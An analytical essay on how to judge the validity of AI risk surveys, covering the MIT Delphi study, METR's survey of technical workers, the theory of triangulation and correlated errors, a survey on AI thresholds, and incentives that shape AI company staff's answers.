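The calculation was possible only because both groups had rated 40 models. The best-known results of AI risk surveys are single numbers, such as the median of 10% that AI Impacts' respondents gave for extinction or a similar outcome. If a developer's staff gave a median of 8% on the same question, there would be only one pair of numbers, which is too few to calculate a correlation. The two medians could be close because both groups judge the risk accurately, or because both would give about the same number whatever the risk was. Telling these apart requires both groups to rate several cases that differ in risk.

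Surveying another thousand researchers would make the median more precise, but each source would still provide only one extinction probability. The surveyors need many objects that each method can measure, and the choice of objects determines what they are testing.

If the objects are AI models, a correlation shows whether staff and outsiders agree about which models are more dangerous, which is closest to what a company needs to know before a release. But newer models tend to be more capable, so the two groups could agree closely just by giving newer models higher ratings. Comparing only models of the same generation would remove most of that effect, but it would also exclude most of the models and make the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7 with 40 models, and from about −0.2 to 0.9 with ten.

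Surveyors can instead use risks as the objects being rated and check whether two sources rank fraud, bioweapons and job losses in the same order. The constructs must then be properties of the risks, such as how likely each one is and how hard it would be to prevent. Agreement on the ranking would help someone divide a safety budget, but it gives no information about whether a particular model is safe.

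The objects can also be respondents, in which case the correlation shows whether the people who give high answers by one method also give high answers by another. This requires the same people to answer by both methods, which rules out comparing a staff survey with an outside panel that has different members. But surveyors could ask everyone for a percentage and, a month later, for an answer in the form "1 in X". The Forecasting Research Institute tested those formats on different groups of people. It found that the format changes the typical answer, but could not tell whether the same individuals would be the most worried in both formats.

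Correlations also don't measure the level of the answers. If staff gave three risks probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, and outsiders gave them 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation would be perfect even though the two groups disagreed by a factor of ten. A matrix could therefore meet all four of Campbell and Fiske's criteria without showing whether the chance of extinction is nearer 10% or 0.1%.

### The MIT Delphi study

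*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT survey of 272 experts. This survey comes closer to what a matrix needs because it covers 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

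The experts came from 37 countries and needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Only nine experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, too few to compare developers' staff with outsiders.

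For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
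|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The five severity scores lie within 0.05 points of one another. Mitigations lowered the scores of all 24 risks by similar amounts, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. These risks may be about equally serious, or the experts' general worry about AI may have influenced all their answers.

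The severity scale hides some differences because each level covers a hundredfold range. In money, "minor" means $10,000 to $1 million, "substantial" means $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" means $100 million to $10 billion. A risk that costs ten times as much as another should therefore score only about half a point higher. The chances of catastrophe vary more than the severity scores, from 12.8% to 21.5% among the top five, but even the intervals around those two figures overlap.

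Two risks can have similar averages for different reasons. For example, two experts might estimate the chance of catastrophe from each of two risks, with both risks averaging 17.5%. If one expert says 30% for both risks and the other says 5% for both, they differ in how worried they are about AI generally. If one says 30% and 5% and the other says 5% and 30%, they disagree about which risk is serious. If both say 17.5% for both risks, they agree that the risks are equal. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, publishes a heatmap of the experts' average answers, but readers can't distinguish these cases from averages alone.

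There are good reasons to suspect that general worry affects the ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and may be most concerned about risks in their own specialities. If cyber specialists rate cyberattacks as very serious and inequality specialists do the same for inequality, both risks will get high scores even though neither group has compared them.

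The categories overlap too. The study's supplement says they were designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote says that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" is partly a cause of other risks on the list, since companies in a race may release unsafe systems. Experts who gave such categories similar ratings may have been thinking of the same disasters. That would be a reasonable way to answer, but the survey would then have measured fewer than 24 separate constructs.

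The number of separate constructs greatly affects any estimate that combines the results. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but it would be only 10% if all 18 were names for the same risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

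The method clearly distorted the ratings for one risk, which was harm to AI systems themselves if they turn out to be capable of suffering. Experts rated this risk low, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale had AI systems as victims, and several experts said their answers reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the risk out of their main charts.

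The experts also used similar five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. Members of the public affected by AI typically got 4 or 5 for vulnerability but 2 or 3 for responsibility, while companies that build general-purpose AI got 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. This is discriminant evidence, because a general tendency to give high ratings would have raised both scores. But experts could distinguish vulnerability from responsibility and still be unable to distinguish the probabilities of 24 disasters.

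The study also used something like a second method, in which all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. This removes the effect of general worry, since someone alarmed by everything still gets only three choices. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got at most about 12.5%.

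Three of these five risks are also among the five with the highest severity scores. Two random lists of five from 24 risks would share three or more only about 4% of the time, so the overlap is modest evidence of convergence, though not independent evidence, because the same people gave both sets of answers in the same survey. Some risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. This may be because the questions differ or because different people answered them, since only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity. Comparing those 111 people's severity ratings with their own top concerns would help separate the two explanations.

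Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with outside forecasts and find them consistent within an order of magnitude. They cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That standard is loose, since a forecast of 2% would count as consistent with the panel's 20%, and the events aren't the same. Forecasters in some tournaments gave much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe of around 800 million deaths. Neither comparison can support the size of the panel's probabilities.

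Better evidence could come from the experts' individual answers, which the study's organisers have made public. First-round answers are the most useful, because the experts had not yet seen one another's. An analyst could measure how much of the variation comes from differences between experts and how much from differences between risks. If experts who give one risk a high probability do the same for nearly every other risk, and each expert's answers barely vary from risk to risk, general worry is a likely explanation.

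Respondents who give high probabilities for most AI risks may have a habit of using high numbers, but they may also expect AI to improve very quickly, which is a good reason to raise most of the probabilities. A new survey could ask respondents how fast they expect progress to be and compare only those with similar expectations. It could also ask about dangers unrelated to AI, such as a huge volcanic eruption. If the respondents who gave high answers about AI also gave high answers about volcanoes, that would point to a habit of using high numbers.

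Vasco Grilo suggests a related test in a comment on the forum post that announced the study, Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. He wonders how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggests, AI might only have become associated with the risks as people put it into everything, without increasing them. The study's pilot gives his concern some support. The organisers had to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

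Surveyors could run Grilo's test by assigning the two versions of the question at random. The probability from all causes can't be lower than the probability from AI, so the test depends on the size of the gap. A small gap would be hard to interpret on its own, because some experts may believe AI will play a part in most large cyberattacks by 2030. Surveyors could therefore also ask how likely the same losses would be if AI stopped improving today.

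### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey, published in May 2026, covered a narrower subject than the MIT study, but METR did more to check whether people's answers were consistent. Between February and April, 349 technical workers responded, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about speed and value separately because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise skip.

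Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't affect the rest of her work. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so her speed has almost quadrupled. If the website hardly matters to her research, the value of her work has barely changed.

The survey had one question about speed and three about value. One value question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median gain was 3 times for speed, and the three medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher, but was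 surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

The difference between the medians is weak evidence that respondents separated speed from value. If every respondent had simply doubled her answer about value to get her answer about speed, the medians would still differ as expected, but the two sets of answers would be perfectly correlated. A discriminant test would check whether answers about value correlate more strongly with one another than with answers about speed.

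The answers to the value questions didn't agree as METR had intended. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should say that she would have produced half the value in one month, but the answers to those two questions differed by a meaningful amount. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because splitting work among several people takes extra effort, but it found no clear sign of this. If a company treated a doubling of value as a warning sign, its typical employee could have reached that level on one question and be well short of it on another.

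METR describes the correlations between the value measures as moderate. It removed only a small share of respondents, but its test was lenient, so this is not strong evidence of consistency. A respondent whose answer about copies was three times as large as their answer about months received one penalty point, and METR removed only those with more than five points. About two thirds of respondents triggered at least one warning. By far the most common warning was for working hours that added up to an impossible total, which suggests carelessness more than confusion about AI.

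In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the survey measured two constructs by a single method, so the correlations between the value questions are stronger evidence of reliability than of convergent validity. A respondent who overestimates AI's value in months will probably also overestimate it in copies a minute later. As METR points out, she may also make her answers match because she guesses that the surveyors will compare them. METR concedes that, even with these checks, "we have little means to test whether perceptions match reality". Its earlier randomised trial found that developers overestimated how much time AI saved them.

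A few of the paper's other checks went beyond the workers' own estimates. One examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two of them had published work that could be examined, and the paper expressed confidence that both had overstated their gains. Seven extreme cases can't show how far typical respondents exaggerate, but the check did compare respondents' claims with their work.

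METR also asked how much of their salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29%. It considers this weak evidence, partly because employers rather than workers get most of the benefit. It suggests that a future survey take some respondents' AI tools away for a month, with a known probability, which would give people more reason to think about their answers.

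Analysing records of people's work is a more distinct method. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time the agent saved. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times on tasks done with the agent. The author thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower and treats these figures as a rough upper limit. If the same people also estimated their own gains, researchers could check whether those with the largest savings in the transcripts reported the largest gains. Seven people would be too few for this, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

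Staff surveys at AI companies could also ask about more than one quantity. In an analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, METR (2026) distinguishes how much code researchers write, how valuable their research is and how fast the company's research goes. Researchers may write code that adds nothing to the research, for instance because they enjoy coding with AI, and research also depends on computing power. The author guesses that a company's research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If that is roughly right, employees should report the largest gain in code and the smallest in the speed of the company's research. Employees who gave about the same number for all three would probably be reporting a general impression of how useful AI is.

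## Triangulation and independent errors

Employees who can tell a gain in code from a gain in research may still misjudge the size of both. To check whether consistent answers are also true when there is no ground truth, researchers usually turn to triangulation, which means testing a claim with several sources or methods whose likely errors differ. The idea is that these would rarely be wrong in the same way, so if they agree, they are probably right.

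### The argument from agreement

In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), Webb, Campbell and colleagues made this case to social scientists, who they thought relied too heavily on interviews and questionnaires. When a museum asks visitors about their favourite exhibit, some will name whatever sounds most cultured. The museum can also check how quickly the floor tiles around each exhibit wear out. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, staff had to replace the tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Tile wear can mislead too, for instance if the exhibit is on the way to the exit, but it doesn't depend on visitors' wish to seem cultured. If visitors name the chicks as their favourite and the tiles there also wear out fastest, the best explanation is that people like the chicks.

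The sociologist Norman Denzin extended the idea in *The Research Act* (1970), pointing out that researchers can vary the data, the investigators, the theory or the method. Comparing a staff survey with an outside panel varies the people surveyed but not the method.

The philosopher William Wimsatt expressed the argument mathematically in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). If each of *m* sources has the same probability *p* of failing, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. If each source has a 20% chance of failing, three sources all fail 0.8% of the time, and ten all fail about once in ten million times.

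Spelled out, the argument that agreement makes a claim probable has four premises:

1. The sources answer the same question and give the same answer.
2. Each source is more likely to give that answer if the claim is true than if it is false.
3. If the claim is false, nothing pushes the sources towards the same wrong answer.
4. The claim was plausible enough beforehand for this much evidence to make it probable.

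Suppose we start by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a model has a dangerous ability. An expert says "yes" 60% of the time when such claims are true and 20% of the time when they are false. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, and multiplying the odds by 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second "yes" from an equally accurate, fully independent expert raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second expert copied the first, the probability stays at 25%.

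The starting point matters because the same two independent experts would raise the probability of a claim from 0.1% to only 0.9%. The sources must also carry some information about the claim. If experts say "yes" equally often whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand of them would leave the probability at 10%. Nobody has shown that researchers' answers about extinction are more informative than this.

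The type of question affects how surprising agreement is. Two people who get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but wrong estimates of a distance usually differ. Surveys on AI risk often ask for percentages, which should make a chance match less likely. But many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so two groups with nothing else in common could easily have the same median.

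Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy, and even partial copying greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability, and each expert, judging alone, says "yes" 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Two independent "yes" answers raise the probability to 50%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the second expert copied the first. Her chance of repeating the "yes" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and the final probability is 31% instead of 50%.

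Adding sources doesn't help against a mistake they all share. If there is a 5% chance that one misconception misleads every source, the probability that they are all wrong is at least 5%, whether there are three or ten thousand.

Wimsatt describes a case in which biologists missed such a mistake. They were studying how much evolution depends on group selection, in which some groups survive or reproduce better than others. Several had built mathematical models, and almost all the models implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then a biologist named Wade bred flour beetles in a laboratory and found that group selection could overpower opposing selection among individuals.

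Wade re-examined 12 of the models and found five common assumptions that were all unrealistic and each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Some of the modellers favoured group selection and others doubted it, but they still made the same mistakes. Likewise, a panel that balances optimists and pessimists about AI may still share an assumption that neither side has noticed.

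### When varied evidence confirms less

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used a simple model of testing to show that a second "yes" from the same source can sometimes give stronger support than a "yes" from a new, independent one.

In a simplified version of their model, a reliable source always gives the true answer, while an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose that a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, that an unreliable source says "yes" 20% of the time, and that the claim has a 10% prior probability of being true. A single "yes" raises that probability to 20%. The table shows the probability after two.

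| Where the two "yes" answers come from | Chance of both if the claim is true | Chance of both if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 13.0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| One source asked twice, which answers at random if unreliable | 23.2% | 3.2% | 45% |
| One source asked twice, which repeats its answer if unreliable | 36.0% | 16.0% | 20% |

Asking again works best with a source that might be answering at random, because consistent answers are evidence that it isn't. An unreliable source would say "yes" twice only 4% of the time, so two "yes" answers raise the chance that the source is reliable from 20% to 38%. If *r* is the chance that a source is reliable and *a* is the chance that an unreliable one says "yes", asking the same source again is better than asking a different one whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which is 0.64 in this example, is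 more than 0.5.

François Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data gets the same number both times, however bad the data are. The bottom row of the table shows this extreme case, where the second answer adds no information. Claveau finds that two independent sources are again better than one source used twice when unreliable sources are consistently biased.

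His example from physics shows why a new source can help even if it isn't fully independent. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to have measured neutrinos, a type of particle, travelling faster than light. Another team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but its own detector. A problem with the beam could have misled both teams, but a fault in OPERA's equipment could not have affected ICARUS, and physicists eventually traced OPERA's result to such a fault.

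Survey respondents are much more like Claveau's economist than like a source that answers at random, because people who misjudge a model tend to do so consistently. Surveying a second group therefore helps most if that group would make different mistakes.

But Claveau also finds that once sources can be partly independent, more independence doesn't always mean stronger support. Agreement is misleading when sources tend to make the same mistake, and sources can be linked without having that tendency. Suppose two forecasting teams learned from the same teacher. If the teacher was good, both teams are reliable, and if not, each makes its own unrelated mistakes. The teams' reliability is completely linked, yet their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams, because the arithmetic is the same as for the source that answers at random.

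### Choosing a source that can rule something out

Surveyors can seldom find a fully independent source, so they usually have to choose among partly independent ones. Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) suggests choosing a source that could rule out a rival explanation of why the existing sources agree.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first thought the movement might come from the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, so he tried other plants and saw the same thing. The cause could still have been something common to all pollen, or a vital force in living matter, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these moved too. Later scientists concluded that molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

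Brown's experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. They shared most of their conditions, so a flaw in one would have been a reason to distrust the others. Schupbach argues that they supported the conclusion anyway, because each eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. To eliminate a rival explanation in this way, both it and the favoured explanation must account for the earlier results, but the favoured one must predict that the new source will agree with them and the rival that it won't. How much a successful test strengthens the conclusion depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it fitted the earlier results.

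In a hypothetical case, a developer's staff and an outside panel agree that a model can't plan a cyberattack. We think there is a 50% chance that they are right, a 40% chance that both groups relied on the same flawed test, and a 10% chance of some other explanation. To get another opinion, a new panel could read the same test results, or a team of security specialists could spend a month trying to get the model to plan one.

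| Explanation of the agreement | Probability now | Chance that a new panel agrees | Chance that the specialists fail to get an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Both groups relied on the same flawed test | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| Something else | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The probability that the model can't do it rises from 50% to only 52% if the new panel agrees, but to 84% if the specialists fail. Even a panel of a thousand members could not separate the first two explanations, because both predict that the panel will agree.

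The specialists' test is informative because it could have produced the opposite result. If they had gotten the model to plan an attack, the 50% would have fallen to about 6%. The example allows a 5% chance that they misread the result, so the figure would not have fallen to zero. A company that wants reassurance may prefer the new panel because the specialists' test could have produced bad news.

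Schupbach's approach suits AI surveys better than a demand for full independence, because surveyors can use it to decide what to look for next. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the rival explanation first. The biologists who modelled group selection couldn't test for their shared assumptions until Wade noticed them. Margherita Harris examines the limits of the approach for theoretical models in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025). Those limits may also apply to extinction forecasts, because respondents are reporting what their own picture of the future implies rather than anything they have observed.

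### When the sources disagree

Sources often contradict each other, and the argument from agreement provides no method for handling those cases. Webb and colleagues warned that attempts to confirm a finding by several methods often produce disappointing and inconsistent results, which are also hard to publish.

In *Rerum Concordia Discors* (2012), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that a central problem for robustness arguments is that evidence from different methods often conflicts. The methods may also measure such different things that it is hard to tell whether their results conflict at all. He argues that scientists therefore need a principled way to combine evidence before they can say what it supports overall.

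Anyone who decides which expert to trust after seeing the answers can choose the conclusion. Suppose experts say "yes" to 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. They then say "no" to 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so a "yes" triples the odds that a claim is true and a "no" halves them. If the claim starts at a probability of 10%, one "yes" and one independent "no" multiply the odds by 3 × ½ = 1.5, which gives 14%. Discarding the "no" gives 25% instead, and discarding the "yes" gives 5%.

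Reporting only the sources that agree is even worse. If a company asks five experts who each answer by tossing a coin, the chance that at least two say "yes" is 81%. A report that mentions only those two would seem to show agreement between independent experts. Surveyors can prevent this by announcing beforehand which sources they will use and how much weight each will get.

Webb and colleagues recommend setting those weights higher for measures with less irrelevant variation and for measures that don't share a bias with the others. This is better than counting votes. They quote a remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred eyewitnesses who swore that no dog had passed. By this standard, one successful demonstration of a dangerous ability should outweigh a panel that thinks the model lacks it. A failed demonstration is weaker evidence, since the testers may not have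 tried hard enough.

Disagreement can also be useful. Wimsatt's method includes explaining why a result holds under some conditions and fails under others. Researchers should check whether two surveys measured the same construct before choosing between them. The MIT panel and the forecasting tournaments, for example, dealt with catastrophes of very different sizes, so averaging their probabilities would not give the probability of any particular event.

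### The effective number of respondents

A surveyor who has no new kind of source can still invite more people. How much they add depends on how closely their errors are related. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the limits in a 1985 paper on information from dependent sources, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose *n* people give estimates that are equally noisy, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

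variance of the average = (variance of one person's error / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With independent people the last bracket would be 1. We can therefore ask how many independent people would produce an average with the same variance, and the answer is the effective number of respondents:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table applies the formula to the sizes of three surveys: Anthropic's poll of 16 staff, MIT's panel of 272 experts and AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers.

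| Correlation between errors | 16 people | 272 people | 1,580 people | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 272 | 1,580 | none |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

MIT's panel is 17 times as large as Anthropic's, but if the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.3, it is equivalent to only about 14% more independent respondents. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice, makes 1,580 researchers equivalent to about 20 independent ones. For a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people are surveyed.

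These correlations are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real ones for these surveys. To measure them, a researcher would need many questions with known answers, to see whether people's errors tended to go in the same direction. The spread of answers to a single question doesn't help, because answers can range from 0% to 99% and still have an average that is far too high.

The design of a survey can also affect the correlation. When MIT's experts revised their answers after seeing one another's, they may have corrected some mistakes and spread others. The formula describes averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to a yes-or-no poll like Anthropic's. Separate arguments can also share errors. Anthropic has given "four independent reasons" for one of its judgements, but they could all fail together if they depend on the same assumption.

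### The error that agreement cannot reveal

The correlation has two sources, which we can separate by writing each person's answer as a sum:

answer = truth + error shared by all + error of the group + individual error

If everyone overestimates the danger by the same amount, that is a shared error. If staff underestimate it because they know how to avoid the model's worst faults, that is a group error. Individual error is whatever remains, such as an error caused by one person's bad mood or misreading of the question.

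Now suppose that staff and outsiders rate the danger of a model from 0 to 100. To compare them, we subtract one group's average from the other's. Everyone is judging the same model, so the truth cancels out, and so does the shared error:

difference between averages = difference between group errors + difference between average individual errors

If staff average 45 and outsiders average 47, the small difference is evidence that the group errors are small too, unless individual errors happened to cancel them out. But it gives no information about the shared error. The true danger could be 46, with no shared error, or 20, with a shared error that raises every answer by 26 points. The answers would be the same in both cases, because adding any number to the truth and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every answer unchanged. No analysis of the answers alone can therefore separate the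 truth from the shared error.

The usual margin of error is misleading for the same reason. Suppose that the shared error is typically about 10 points, the group error about 5 and the individual error about 20. These are standard deviations, so we square them to get variances. With two groups of 100 people each, the variance of the overall average is:

10² + 5²/2 + 20²/200 = 100 + 12.5 + 2 = 114.5

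The typical error is the square root, 10.7 points. A surveyor who treated all 200 people as independent would count only the individual variation and report a standard error of about 1.4. Expanding the survey to 20 groups of 1,000 people would reduce the actual error only to 10.1, because adding groups and people does not reduce the shared variance of 100.

In this model, adding a second group helps more when the two groups share less error. Suppose that shared error accounts for 10% of the variance in people's errors, group error for 20% and individual error for 70%. Errors then correlate at 0.3 between colleagues and at 0.1 between people from different groups. Sixteen staff are equivalent to 2.9 people with independent errors, and adding more staff could never raise that number above 3.3. Giving equal weight to the staff average and the average of 272 outsiders raises it to 4.7. It would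 be 6.2 if the groups had no shared error and colleagues' errors still correlated at 0.3.

Surveying a second group helps mainly against errors peculiar to the first. Staff and outside experts may have incentives and information in common, which would add to the error they share, and their agreement would not expose it. To estimate that shared error, a researcher needs something besides the answers, such as a known truth or a measurement that the same error could not have affected.

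### The thresholds survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of triangulation in AI policy. A threshold is a predefined point above which an AI system needs extra safety measures, and may be based, for example, on the system's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI policy programme and Oxford University, collected opinions on thresholds in two ways during 2024.

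The researchers invited 379 people to take the expert survey, and 166 responded, rating up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts. The researchers also held a public consultation with six open questions, which they advertised on the OECD's AI website, by email and on LinkedIn. In total, 45 people took part in the consultation.

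They use "data triangulation" mostly to mean a way of analysing the written comments. They combined the comments from both sources, and three analysts independently judged which were relevant to each theme. The analysts kept a comment if at least two of them agreed it was relevant, then sorted the comments into categories. This limits the influence of one analyst's misreading, which is what Denzin meant by varying the investigators. But combining the comments does not test whether experts and the public reach the same conclusion separately.

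The paper also reports separate results, so readers can make that comparison on some points. The clearest agreement is about computing power. The experts gave an average rating of 1.20 to the statement that computing power thresholds shouldn't be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks. In the consultation, 26 participants said such thresholds should complement other kinds, and 25 said computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk.

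Shared reading could also explain this agreement, since many participants had read the same papers. The two publications cited most often in the consultation, with 11 and 8 mentions, were by partners in the expert survey. One was about risk thresholds and the other about thresholds based on computing power. The consultation opened by asking which publications people had found useful, which may have reminded them of those papers before they gave their own views. The expert survey prompted participants more directly, because the statement itself began with the reason, "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk".

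The two groups also overlapped. Schuett and colleagues say that three people took part in both, but their published lists have four names in common: Yoshua Bengio, Lennart Heim, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Tom David. Heim co-wrote the paper on computing power. The overlap could be larger, because only 54 of the experts agreed to have their names published.

The shared view may still be right, since the common papers may have persuaded people with good arguments. But in Schupbach's terms, the consultation couldn't rule out that people agreed because they had read the same papers. A better test would be to ask specialists who knew neither paper, without suggesting a reason, and see whether they raised the same objection.

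The comparison gives better evidence about what people in this policy community thought in 2024 and why. It also partly corrects for the expert survey's fixed list of statements. Eleven consultation participants suggested thresholds based on how autonomously a system can act, and five suggested thresholds based on its economic impact, neither of which had its own statement in the survey. Webb and colleagues wanted methods to offset one another's weaknesses in this way, but filling a gap in a questionnaire doesn't show that the answers are correct.

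In the expert survey, private-sector respondents slightly disagreed on average (−0.17) that thresholds based on computing power should be used to select systems for further scrutiny, while other respondents tended to agree (0.79). In the model above, this gap of almost one point is a difference between groups, which a comparison can detect.

Comparing the expert survey with the consultation would not reveal an assumption that both share. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate, and may have implied that they are desirable. The consultation invited comments on risk thresholds and asked what should happen to systems that exceed them. Some participants questioned the whole approach anyway. But people who thought thresholds were a bad idea had less reason to respond to either, so broad agreement about how to set thresholds is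 weak evidence that governments should use them.

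## Incentives shared by developers' staff and outside experts

Interests affect who replies to a survey, and they can also change what people believe about a model and what they are willing to write down. Developers' staff and outside experts share some of these interests.

### How an incentive reaches an answer

Incentives and convictions help determine who works in the field, so a staff survey reaches people who stay but misses those whose convictions led them to leave. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in one of Palisade Research's interviews that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

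Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think its models are dangerous. If 15 of those 30 leave, and only 7 of the other 70 do, the share who are worried falls from 30% to 19% although nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also raise estimates. Many people join an AI safety charity because they already think the danger is serious, so a panel recruited from such charities would be worried even if the charities had no influence on their staff.

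Incentives can also change what people sincerely believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident, gave both sides the same documents and asked them to predict the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, even though accurate predictions earned a small bonus. When participants learned their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards, so the role seems to have affected how people read the evidence.

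AI researchers usually read about a model's dangers after accepting a job and shares in the company, which is the order that produced more bias in the bargaining experiment. An outside expert who joins a charity before studying the evidence is in the same position. The experiment shows that people can misjudge evidence in their own favour while trying to be accurate, but it can't show how large the effect is at an AI company.

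People sometimes report something they don't believe. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may still give the answer that lets the release go ahead, especially if managers can see who gave which answer. Anthropic could identify respondents in its survey of 16 staff, since it messaged five of them directly about their answers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for better protection for whistleblowers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* notes that all the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. At the time, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign exit agreements, though the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would change the paperwork.

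Anonymity helps only with this last problem. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, runs an anonymous survey of staff at six developers and promises not to rank the companies, so that nobody can help or hurt an employer by answering. But an employee who has convinced herself that a model is safe will give the same answer whether or not the survey is anonymous, and one who resigned last year won't receive it.

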